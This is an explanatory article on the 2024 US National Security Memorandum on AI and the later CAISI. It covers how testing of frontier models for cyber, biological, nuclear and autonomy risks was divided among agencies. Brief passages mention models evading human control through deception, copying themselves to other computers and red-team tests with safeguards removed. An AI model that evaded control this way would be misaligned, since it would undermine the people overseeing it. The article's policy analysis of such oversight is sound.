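# How the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI Divided Responsibility for Frontier AI, and What Became of the Division

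## The memorandum and the agencies it named

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024 and President Donald Trump rescinded on 5 June 2026. Much of it concerned the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence. It also dealt with the newer problem of how the government should find out whether a commercial AI model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and which agency should be responsible for this. A White House fact sheet published the same day, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), described it as the first national security memorandum on AI. The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), came with a classified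 annex on matters such as adversaries' use of AI.

### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the President to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. The name changes with the administration. EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* lists "National Security Presidential Directive" under George W. Bush and "Presidential Policy Directive" under Barack Obama; Trump issues "National Security Presidential Memoranda". Presidents have also interpreted "national security" broadly. Ronald Reagan used such a directive in 1986 to help American machine tool makers, and Biden used one in 2022 to order investigations of fishing vessels suspected of forced labour.

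Calling a directive a memorandum rather than an executive order makes little legal difference. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Executive Orders* (2014) that executive orders, presidential memoranda and proclamations differ more in form than in substance, because a President can use any of them to direct officials. Any of them can have the force of law if the President has a legitimate claim of authority and publishes the directive.

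A presidential directive binds officials. It usually affects private citizens only indirectly, through changes in how officials carry out existing law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explained for executive orders. NSM-25 followed this pattern. Its orders are addressed to agencies ("Commerce shall", "DOE shall"), and it describes AI developers' participation as "voluntary". Even the first round of model testing was "subject to private sector cooperation", so a developer that declined to take part broke no rule.

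The memorandum also provided no money. Its closing section made every task subject to the availability of appropriations, which only Congress can provide. The clause is routine. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Trump Broadcasts His National Security Directives*, noticed the same wording in the first directive of Trump's first term and read it as acknowledging legal and fiscal reality. But it meant that an agency told to build a new testing capability had to pay for the staff and computers from its existing budget or ask Congress for more money.

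The same section of NSM-25 left untouched any authority that a statute already gave an agency, so the memorandum could arrange the agencies' work but could not change their legal powers. It also gave nobody a right to sue under the memorandum, so if an agency missed a deadline, the pressure to act had to come from the President and the White House staff.

A later President can withdraw a memorandum with a signature. After the November 2024 election, the law firm Covington told its clients that it remained to be seen whether the new administration would rescind, replace or keep NSM-25.

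### The executive order behind it

Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of 30 October 2023, gave the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a draft of the memorandum, which became NSM-25. Section 4.8 of the order, which contains this assignment, focuses on the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies and by adversaries. It does not specify who should test a commercial model before release. On testing, NSM-25 drew on the rest of section 4, which had already scattered AI safety tasks across the government. The White House said the memorandum added "clarity on agencies' respective roles and responsibilities".

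One of those earlier tasks did bind companies. In section 4.2 of the order, the White House told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a sufficiently powerful model or intended to. The company had to disclose:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what a model does, and that a thief would want to copy), and how the company guarded them
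- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous or faulty behaviour.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report that too.

Under the order's provisional thresholds, the duty applied to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running continuously at its peak, would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold for a model. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical peak.

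The administration relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry to judge whether it can supply the national defence. The White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had used the act to "compel" developers to report. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the duty broadly in January 2024. According to *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government*, she said companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model, and hand over the safety data.

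Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing frontier AI models or planning to. In September it proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would require companies to notify the bureau each quarter of relevant plans for the next six months and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that only zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and it acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, thirteen days before Biden signed NSM-25.

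When the memorandum appeared, the government's only compulsory power over developers was to require information from them. Under section 4.2 of the order, a company had to report the tests it had run, but the government could not test the model itself or delay its release. The reports also went to a different Commerce office from the one the memorandum put in charge of testing. The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

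### What counts as a frontier AI model

NSM-25 used a looser category than the reporting rule. It defined a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall ability. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples.

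This definition sets a moving standard, because a model leaves the category when better ones overtake it, even though it is no less dangerous than before. The definition also measures general ability rather than harm, contains no number, and names no official to decide which models qualify. That is tolerable for voluntary testing, since nobody faces a penalty for guessing wrong. A compulsory rule needs a threshold that a company can check for itself, and the count of operations supplied one.

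The memorandum also borrowed a second term, "dual-use foundation model", from Executive Order 14110 (White House, 2023). Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if safeguards made it refuse dangerous requests. NSM-25 used the term "frontier models" when it ordered tests and "dual-use foundation models" when it ordered guidance and warnings to developers. In practice the two groups overlap heavily, but they are not the same.

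### The agencies in October 2024

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was the newest agency named in the memorandum. Commerce had announced it in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which dates from 1901 and develops measurements and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and they had little reason to fear it. AISI had no statute of its own, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024, but it did have a working relationship with industry. Covington notes that NIST published draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use models in July 2024, and that in August AISI signed agreements with two American AI companies for access to major new models before and after release. A senior official quoted by CSIS called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute.

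The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy (DOE), maintains the nuclear arsenal and works to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. Congress set it up in 2000. Its budget for fiscal year 2024 was about $24 billion, most of it for warheads, facilities and naval reactors and very little for anything like AI testing. NNSA could offer nuclear weapons experts at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, along with some of the world's largest supercomputers. Executive Order 14110 had already required DOE to build tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce threats, including nuclear, biological and chemical ones.

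The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, is part of the Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. It therefore has experience in both attacking and defending computer systems, which helps in judging whether a model's hacking advice would work. Its AI Security Center was barely a year old in October 2024. The agency does not publish staff numbers or budgets for such units.

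The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2018, had a budget of nearly $3 billion. It advises the operators of power grids, hospitals, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. Under Executive Order 14110, it helped other agencies consider how AI might make these systems more vulnerable. This work gave CISA knowledge of the likely victims of an attack, which is not enough to test frontier models.

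The last group was the intelligence community, the 18 organizations under the Director of National Intelligence, including the CIA and the NSA itself. They study which foreign governments and groups are trying to steal American models and which might use AI for an attack. A laboratory test can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon, but testers need intelligence to know whether anyone abroad is in a position to use that help.

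### Why some tests have to be secret

In an ordinary safety test, testers can openly question a model, grade its answers and report their findings to the developer. They can't do this openly when the correct answers are secret. To grade a model's account of a nuclear weapon's design, for example, the examiner needs the true design. The results are sensitive too, because anyone who saw which answers were right would know which parts of the model's advice to trust. In cyber operations, comparing a model with the government's own tools could reveal what those tools can do.

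Most secret information in the US government is secret because an official has decided that its release would damage national security. Access requires a security clearance and a need to know. Nuclear weapons information is subject to stricter rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a category called restricted data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Data in these fields is restricted from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, until the government removes it from the category. People in the field call such information "born secret".

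This doctrine is hard to apply to AI. If a model used public physics to correctly work out a detail of a weapon that was still secret, its output might be restricted data even though no secret document had leaked. Courts have barely tested how far the doctrine applies to information in private hands. NSM-25 evidently addresses a problem of this kind, because it asked DOE to advise whether the department's test results called for steps to prevent unauthorized disclosure of restricted data.

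A government that checks whether an AI model can help design a pathogen may appear to be designing one itself, so the White House asked for safeguards to ensure that nobody would mistake the evaluations for "offensive capability development".

Most of a developer's engineers hold no security clearance, so they may learn that their model failed a classified test without learning which question it failed. If the test must run inside a secure government facility, the company may also have to send the model's weights there, and they are its most valuable trade secret.

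### One model, several fields of danger

Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear and space technology had inspired the memorandum. But the government had owned the bomb and could decide which of its own laboratories would handle it, whereas frontier models belonged to companies. NSM-25 acknowledged that the recent leap in AI had occurred "mostly outside of Government".

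A single model could also pose dangers in every agency's field. The same system can write software, look for flaws in it, explain a virology paper and answer questions about reactor physics. AISI could talk to the company but had no nuclear weapons scientists. NNSA had the scientists, but their knowledge was largely secret and the agency did not generally deal with software firms. The NSA understood cyberattacks, but a company with customers abroad might hesitate to be seen handing an unreleased product to a spy agency. If each agency approached the developer separately, the company would face several sets of tests and possibly conflicting advice, all of which it was free to refuse. Biden's staff had to decide which agency should deal with a privately built model, and what the others should do after that.

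## How the memorandum divided the work

Section 3.3 of NSM-25 made AISI responsible for dealing with developers and for running most of the unclassified tests. The NSA and the Department of Energy, which held the relevant classified information, would run classified tests in their own fields and pass the results to AISI. If any agency found something alarming, AISI would tell the developer.

### The point of contact

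Clause (c) made the Commerce Department, acting through AISI, the "primary" government contact for developers on voluntary testing, both before and after a model's release. The word "primary" left room for other contacts, so companies and the NSA could still approach each other directly, but a developer that wanted to deal with one office now knew which one to call.

The clause also required Commerce to build an "enduring capability" to lead open testing before release. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum line by line in the center's *Noteworthy* (2024). One of them, Caleb Withers, saw this requirement as a more sustained approach than Executive Order 14110, which had called for many one-time reports.

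The open tests had to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning what a model can do without a person directing it. Where appropriate, they also had to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Geoffrey Gertz, another of the CNAS researchers, welcomed the privacy tests but thought they would work better if the country also had a comprehensive federal privacy law, which Congress had never passed.

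Nuclear risk lay outside AISI's remit because clause (c) reserves it for DOE. The exclusion is in the sentence about unclassified testing, so it applied even when nothing in the test was secret. AISI could ask a model about pathogens or malware, but questions about warhead physics belonged to DOE even if the answers were public. Biosecurity stayed with Commerce, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in its summary of the clause. The memorandum gives no reason for the difference, but it is probably the "born secret" rule for nuclear data, since no comparable rule covers biology.

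The other exclusion, in clause (d), kept AISI from judging whether a model suited the government's own national security work. The agency that wanted to use the model made that decision, and agencies could still test any model they might buy, even before its public release. Two government teams could therefore be testing the same unreleased model at the same time, one to see whether a criminal could misuse it and the other to see whether it was good enough to buy.

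Companies might confuse those two tests. In *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of reactions from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Colin Shea-Blymyer warned that AISI could receive complaints from vendors whose products another agency had dropped. He thought AISI would have to explain to industry its own role and that of the purchasing agencies.

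Clause (e) then gave AISI a list of work. It had to:

- pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release
- issue guidance telling developers how to measure dangerous capabilities, build safeguards and check that the safeguards work
- develop or recommend benchmarks for general ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning
- report to the President every year.

The first tests had to check whether a model could help with offensive cyber operations or with biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour by itself, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. Withers liked the benchmark task because it was not limited to particular weapons. He argued that the main weakness of models in 2024 was that they lost track of what they were doing during long tasks, and that a model that overcame this could matter for hacking, weapons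 experiments and military research.

### The classified tests

Clause (f) required the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of whether a model could detect, produce or worsen offensive cyber threats. The testers had to judge how much a misused model would speed up an attack. This work overlaps with AISI's open cyber tests, and a CSIS explainer mistakenly listed it among the orders to AISI. The memorandum assigns it to the NSA and gives AISI a coordinating role.

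DOE's assignment was the most detailed. Acting mainly through NNSA, it had to seek to build facilities for both secret and open tests of nuclear and radiological risk (the latter includes "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion). The order specified:

- automated evaluations, which DOE would keep up to date
- an interface through which human experts could try to draw dangerous answers out of a model
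- the technical and legal means to move models quickly and securely into the facilities, whether they belonged to the government or a company or had weights that anyone could download.

DOE had to finish its initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days after NNSA received it at a suitable level of classification. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on specialised material). Withers explained that good task-specific data can make a model much more capable, and that governments hold much of this data in fields such as nuclear weapons. An unclassified test may therefore understate what a hostile state could do with the same model.

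The memorandum was less definite about chemical and biological weapons. Clause (g) begins "The United States Government shall advance classified evaluations", which makes no particular agency responsible. Three smaller orders follow. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and AISI had to write a roadmap for future classified tests, DHS had to supply expertise and threat information, and DOE had to set up a pilot project with facilities able to run such tests.

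CISA, also part of DHS, got no models to test. It had to go on applying AISI's guidance in its work on critical infrastructure.

The memorandum required any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing, subject to the usual protections for classified information. The rule had no exception for tests that an agency ran before buying a model, so a danger discovered by a government customer should have reached AISI as well. But the protections for classified information could greatly limit what AISI received. If nobody at AISI had clearance for a result, NNSA could comply by sending very little.

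### Tasks, wording and dates

NSM-25 sets its deadlines in days from 24 October 2024. The table converts them to calendar dates and quotes the words that determine how binding each order is.

| Risk or task | Responsible agency | Open or secret | Deadline | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological, chemical and autonomy risks: permanent testing capability | Commerce, through AISI | Open | None | "shall establish" |
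| The same risks: first tests of at least two models | AISI | Open | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | "shall pursue", if companies cooperate |
| Privacy, discrimination and other rights | Commerce, through AISI | Open | None | "shall also, as appropriate, address" |
| Cyber | NSA AI Security Center, with AISI | Secret | 21 February 2025 (day 120) | "shall develop the capability" |
| Nuclear and radiological: testing capability | DOE, mainly through NNSA, with AISI and NSA | Both | 21 February 2025 (day 120) | "shall seek to develop the capability" |
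| Nuclear and radiological: first evaluations | DOE | Both | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | "shall use the capability" |
| Chemical and biological: roadmap | DOE, DHS and AISI | Plan for secret tests | 22 May 2025 (day 210) | "shall coordinate to develop" |
| Chemical and biological: pilot project | DOE | Secret | 21 July 2025 (day 270) | "shall establish" |
| Autonomy | No agency | Secret | None | No order |
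| Guidance for developers | AISI | Not a test | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | "shall issue" |
| General benchmarks | AISI | Not a test | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | "shall develop or recommend" |
| Standards for publishing biological and chemical models | National Science Foundation, with others | Not a test | 22 April 2025 (day 180) | "shall seek to convene" |
| Computing and AI tools for biosafety, such as screening of DNA orders | Defense, Health, DOE, DHS and others | Not a test | 21 June 2025 (day 240) | "shall, as appropriate, support" |
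| Reports to the President | AISI and DOE separately | Not a test | 21 July 2025 (day 270), then at least yearly | "shall submit" |
| Guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research | White House offices | Not a test | 17 April 2026 (day 540) | "shall develop" |

The memorandum put the NSA under a firmer order than DOE, although both had 120 days. The NSA's order used "shall establish", which it could meet only if the result existed by the deadline, while DOE's used "shall seek to develop", which it could meet by trying. The weaker wording for DOE makes sense, because it needed secure computers, companies willing to send their weights and a lawful way to mix those weights with restricted data. But 60 days after that deadline, DOE had to have used the capability, and nobody seems to have reconciled this requirement with the order only to seek it.

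The memorandum's strongest order to AISI, to establish the permanent testing capability, had no deadline, and it required AISI only to "pursue" tests of two models. It could hardly have required more, since companies might refuse the tests.

The deadlines mattered more than the verbs used to assign the tasks. Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the memorandum was issued. The first deadline in section 3.3 came at 120 days, so his administration did not have to finish any of that section's dated tasks. Elsewhere in the public text, only two deadlines fell within his term, for a working group on procurement (23 November 2024) and a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers (8 December). Three more, on visas, intelligence priorities and recruitment, fell two days after he left.

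### One model's route through the scheme

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model and plans to release it on 1 September 2025, and every agency has met its deadlines.

In June the company contacts AISI, and they agree on terms for the tests. The memorandum lets them decide these terms, including whether AISI gets the weights or only remote access, and whether it sees a version without safeguards. AISI starts its open tests on 1 July. It asks the model to find flaws in software, gives it problems in virology and chemistry, and sets it long tasks to see how much it can do alone.

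AISI also brings in the agencies that run classified tests. NNSA receives the model in a secure facility on 15 July and has 30 days, until 14 August, to complete its initial evaluations. It then has another 30 days to share the results with AISI, so they could arrive as late as 13 September, twelve days after the model goes on sale.

The NSA's tests must be "rapid", but the memorandum sets no time limit for them. If they ended on 10 August and showed that the model could turn a published software flaw into a working attack much faster than the agency expected, the NSA would have until 9 September to tell AISI. It would presumably do so right away, but the sharing rule does not require that, because the deadline is counted from the end of the tests, regardless of when the model is released.

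The memorandum made AISI the primary channel for warning a developer, and recommending what to do, if AISI or any other agency concluded that someone could use the developer's dual-use foundation model to harm the public "significantly". In this case, the NSA would brief AISI, which would tell the company whatever the NSA was willing to have it know. The memorandum does not define "significantly" or set a deadline for the warning. After receiving the warning, the company decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the launch, or release the model on 1 September as planned.

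The final step was reporting to the President. Each year AISI had to send, through the national security adviser, a summary of the safety assessments it had carried out or received. The summary had to cover whether AISI thought safeguards were necessary, how well they had worked, and whether the science behind the tests was good enough. DOE had to send its own yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological results and recommend whether anything needed correcting. Both first reports were due on 21 July 2025, too early to include the results in this example, so the formal account of a model released in September might reach the President the following July.

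Test results for the first two models had a faster route, because AISI had to give feedback on those tests to the national security adviser as well as to the developers. The memorandum does not require this for later models. The NSA also did not have to write a separate report on its model tests. Its findings could reach the President in AISI's summary, or in the general account of NSA activities that the agency had to supply for an appendix to the intelligence community's yearly report.

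### The developer who declines

Suppose the company never answers AISI's letter. Section 3.3 describes the testing as voluntary throughout, so AISI can take no further step before the release, and neither can the NSA or NNSA without the model.

In the autumn of 2024, such a company might still have had to share its safety test results under Executive Order 14110, a duty mentioned in Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi's (2024) Lawfare analysis of the memorandum. Those reports would have covered only the questions the company had chosen. They would have gone to the export control bureau at Commerce, which neither ran nor funded the tests, so the 30-day sharing rule would not clearly have applied. The Secretary of Commerce could still have passed them to AISI. The reporting duty would have ended more than seven months before the imagined model's release in September 2025.

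The government has more ways to test a model after its release. If the company publishes the weights, any agency can download them, and NNSA's facilities were meant to handle such models. The tests could then be thorough, but everyone else would already have the weights, and a warning could not undo the release. If the company sells access and keeps the weights, an agency could sign up as an ordinary customer and test the model with its safeguards on. It could not fine-tune the model as freely as NNSA was supposed to, so it would learn less about what a thief could do with the weights.

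The government's other source of influence was its purchasing power. An agency considering buying the model could insist on testing it first, and clause (d) protected its freedom to do so. This could sway a company that wanted government contracts, but a developer that sold to consumers and had no interest in Pentagon business could stay out of the scheme completely without legal penalty.

### Work that nobody had to do

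No agency could delay a model's release, even if the developer had cooperated from the start. DOE could recommend "corrective action" to the President based on its nuclear findings, but the memorandum included no procedure for the President to act on the recommendation. AISI could recommend safeguards to the developer. The memorandum did not specify whose view the government would adopt if the NSA thought a model was dangerous and AISI thought it was acceptable.

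The memorandum provided for unclassified testing of autonomy but no classified testing. There is a case for this, since a tester doesn't need classified information to see whether a model can copy itself to another computer or work unsupervised for a day. The NSA's cyber tests would also have caught some of the danger, since an autonomous model that breaks into networks is a cyber threat. But other agencies had useful knowledge, such as which systems an uncontrolled model could harm most, and the memorandum didn't require anyone to use it in testing autonomy.

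The gap in chemical and biological testing is harder to defend. AISI would test these risks openly from the start, and the cyber and nuclear agencies had 120 days to prepare classified tests in their own fields. For classified chemical and biological tests, DOE, DHS and AISI had 210 days to write a plan, and DOE had 270 days to start a pilot. No agency had to run a classified biological test on any particular model by any date. CNAS's Withers thought the drafters were right to be cautious, given the risk that other countries would mistake the tests for weapons work. But the government committed first to classified tests in fields where one agency already had an obvious claim to the work, and biology had no such agency.

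### Why the drafters chose this design

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the fullest public explanation in a speech at the National Defense University on the day the memorandum came out, published by the White House as *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He stressed the private sector's lead in AI and how little anyone knew about what would come next. Some experts had told him that progress would accelerate within the decade, others that it would soon level off, and he said policy had to be ready for the whole range. Permanent testing offices suit that uncertainty better than a single study does.

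Sullivan also argued that safety work would speed up adoption, although some people expected it to slow everything down. Uncertainty makes agencies cautious, he said, so they adopt new systems faster once they trust them. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

One reason for making AISI the office that companies dealt with was its staff, whom the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) described as "technical experts who understand this quickly evolving technology." The White House also promised better ways for AISI to work with the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and DOE. According to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*, AISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a spy agency would have had to win that cooperation from scratch.

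In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the evening before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration would turn the companies' voluntary promises into something firmer than "the whims of these CEOs". A senior official replied that the administration was working with Congress on various proposals, and that the memorandum was mainly about commitments the government could make about its own use of AI. The reply accurately described what a presidential memorandum can do, but it left the question of firmer commitments from companies to Congress.

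Later in the same call, an official answered a question about unreliable commercial tools by pointing to the classified testing that DOE and the intelligence community would do. But the question was about the government's own use of AI, which clause (d) separates from the danger a model poses to the public. It would be understandable for companies to confuse the two if the people who had drafted the memorandum did.

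### The argument over the design in 2024

Much of the early reaction to AISI's new role was favorable. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024), Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the part of the memorandum that contained this role the strongest. The free-market R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* highlighted AISI's job as the main channel for advice on reducing risks and counted it among the steps that would make AI more resilient. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents large technology companies, also praised the memorandum and asked officials to keep drawing on industry's expertise.

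Shea-Blymyer at CSET made the most searching criticism of the division itself. He agreed that AISI was the natural place for the work, but he counted eight deliverables due within a year for which it had full or partial responsibility, and he said it lacked the money and staff for them. The memorandum's text supports his count. AISI was solely responsible for the first tests, the guidance, the benchmarks and the annual report, and it shared responsibility for the NSA's and DOE's new testing capabilities, the chemical and biological roadmap and the publishing standards. Sullivan's reply, in effect, was to ask Congress for more money. He said that lawmakers of both parties had given strong signals of support for funding the memorandum's requirements.

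Shea-Blymyer also found the respective roles of AISI and the "expert agencies" unclear. This seems too harsh about who led which test, since section 3.3 is fairly exact on that. But he was right that the memorandum left the split of work within each partnership unclear. "In coordination with AISI" could mean that AISI designed half the test or that the NSA barely consulted it.

Others doubted the timetable. Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) quoted John Miller of ITI, who thought AISI could test two models, or at least begin, within 180 days because it was already working with developers. He was less sure how this order fitted with another to publish guidance on such tests by the same day. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security compared the effort to assembling a plane in flight, because agencies would have to hire experts and get them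 security clearances while the models kept improving. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post that covered military AI, answered that the deadlines came out of months of detailed discussion among the agencies. The optimists had the better case on the two tests, at least, because the memorandum asked for two models and AISI had agreements with two companies that were building them.

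The sharpest disagreement was over whether to compel companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), Hamza Chaudhry praised the decision to strengthen AISI but called it vital to move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements. Castro, by contrast, thought American regulators, especially the antitrust officials pursuing large technology firms, were among the biggest threats to the country's lead in AI. The example of the developer who declines supports Chaudhry, because the scheme worked only if companies chose to cooperate. But Biden could not have fixed that in a memorandum, because only Congress could have given AISI a general power to test models or hold back their release. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, responded to the memorandum by urging the administration to work with Congress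 on "a clearer strategy to engage the private sector".

Several lawyers objected to the secrecy. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, wrote in a collection of responses on the website Just Security that agencies had to report to the President and the national security adviser but not to Congress. In the same collection, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, complained that almost all the work would happen in secret. Patel was mainly concerned with how the government used AI on people, as was the American Civil Liberties Union, which told FedScoop that national security agencies must not police themselves. But Deeks's point applies directly to section 3.3, because no clause required anyone to tell Congress or the public if AISI warned a company about a model and the company released it anyway.

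All of this depended on the next President keeping the arrangement. Castro told Roll Call that if Trump won, his administration would probably "just pull the plug", since the Republican platform included a promise to repeal the executive order behind the memorandum. CSIS thought he might cancel only particular provisions. Wallin was somewhat reassured by the parties' agreement about chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Every deadline in section 3.3 fell after 20 January, and Vivek Chilukuri, who ran the technology programme at CNAS, noted that any deadline after that date would depend on whether the next administration chose to take it up.

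## The office that speaks to AI companies

Castro's forecast that a Trump administration would scrap the arrangement was wrong about AISI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept it inside NIST and let it continue testing models with the companies that built them. Its mission statement also changed, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The word "safety" disappeared, and by 2026 NIST was describing the office's agreements with companies in terms of national security and "the state of international AI competition". That description leaves out privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, which NSM-25 had directed AISI to cover where appropriate.

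### Where the role comes from

On 5 May 2026, with NSM-25 still in force, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not mention the memorandum. It attributes CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" to the direction of Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had assigned that role when the office changed its name. When Trump rescinded NSM-25 a month later, CAISI needed no new instruction to keep dealing with companies.

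Lutnick gave the office a slightly wider role than Biden did, adding joint research and best practices for commercial AI to voluntary testing. But a Secretary can give orders only to his own department, so Lutnick cannot make the NSA or the Department of Energy share test results with the office or send their warnings through it, as the memorandum did. He can also take the role away from the office at any time, without a presidential signature.

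### What a company signs up to

AISI signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk called the institute "ahead of the curve" when NSM-25 came out two months later, because the memorandum directed it to do something it had already arranged. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025.

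The company mainly contributes access to its models. CAISI can test them before and after release and do research with the developer. Companies often supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn that its safeguards work but cannot measure its underlying capability, which matters because a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Although CAISI is a standards office, evaluators from other agencies, including national security experts, may take part, even before a model's release. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

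In return, the company gets information. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The company gets no licence, approval or protection if the model later causes harm, and CAISI has no power to grant any of these.

A company can refuse at every stage, starting with whether to sign an agreement. It can probably sign and still hold a particular model back, because NIST says only that the agreements "enable" evaluation, and its announcement sets no deadline for supplying a model and no penalty for withholding one. Developers "frequently" weaken the safeguards for testers, which implies that they sometimes leave them on. After the tests, the developer can ignore the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the office.

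Companies do cooperate with CAISI, though. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that had not yet been released. NIST did not say how many took place before release, so it is unclear how often the government had time to warn anyone.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also promoted independent firms that evaluate models, although a developer can limit such a firm's access or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the AP what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside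 testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. His point about clearances is strong for the secret tests described earlier but weaker for the open ones, which a well-funded private firm could run.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. He started on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to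 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Commerce gave a different account. It said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) in the Daily Signal. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Both accounts could be partly true, since the White House may have objected and left Commerce to find a replacement. But only the Post's account explains why the department would choose a director, begin to install him and change its mind within the week.

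The replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had been in the job for less than two weeks when CAISI announced the three new agreements. He resigned too on 20 July, as Mitchell (2026) first reported in *SCOOP*. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that Commerce gave no public reason but said it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks.

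Some later accounts treat Fall's departure as another dismissal. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick in a letter on 13 August to justify the White House's ousting of both men. But the letter also says that Fall resigned, and it offers no evidence that anyone forced him out.

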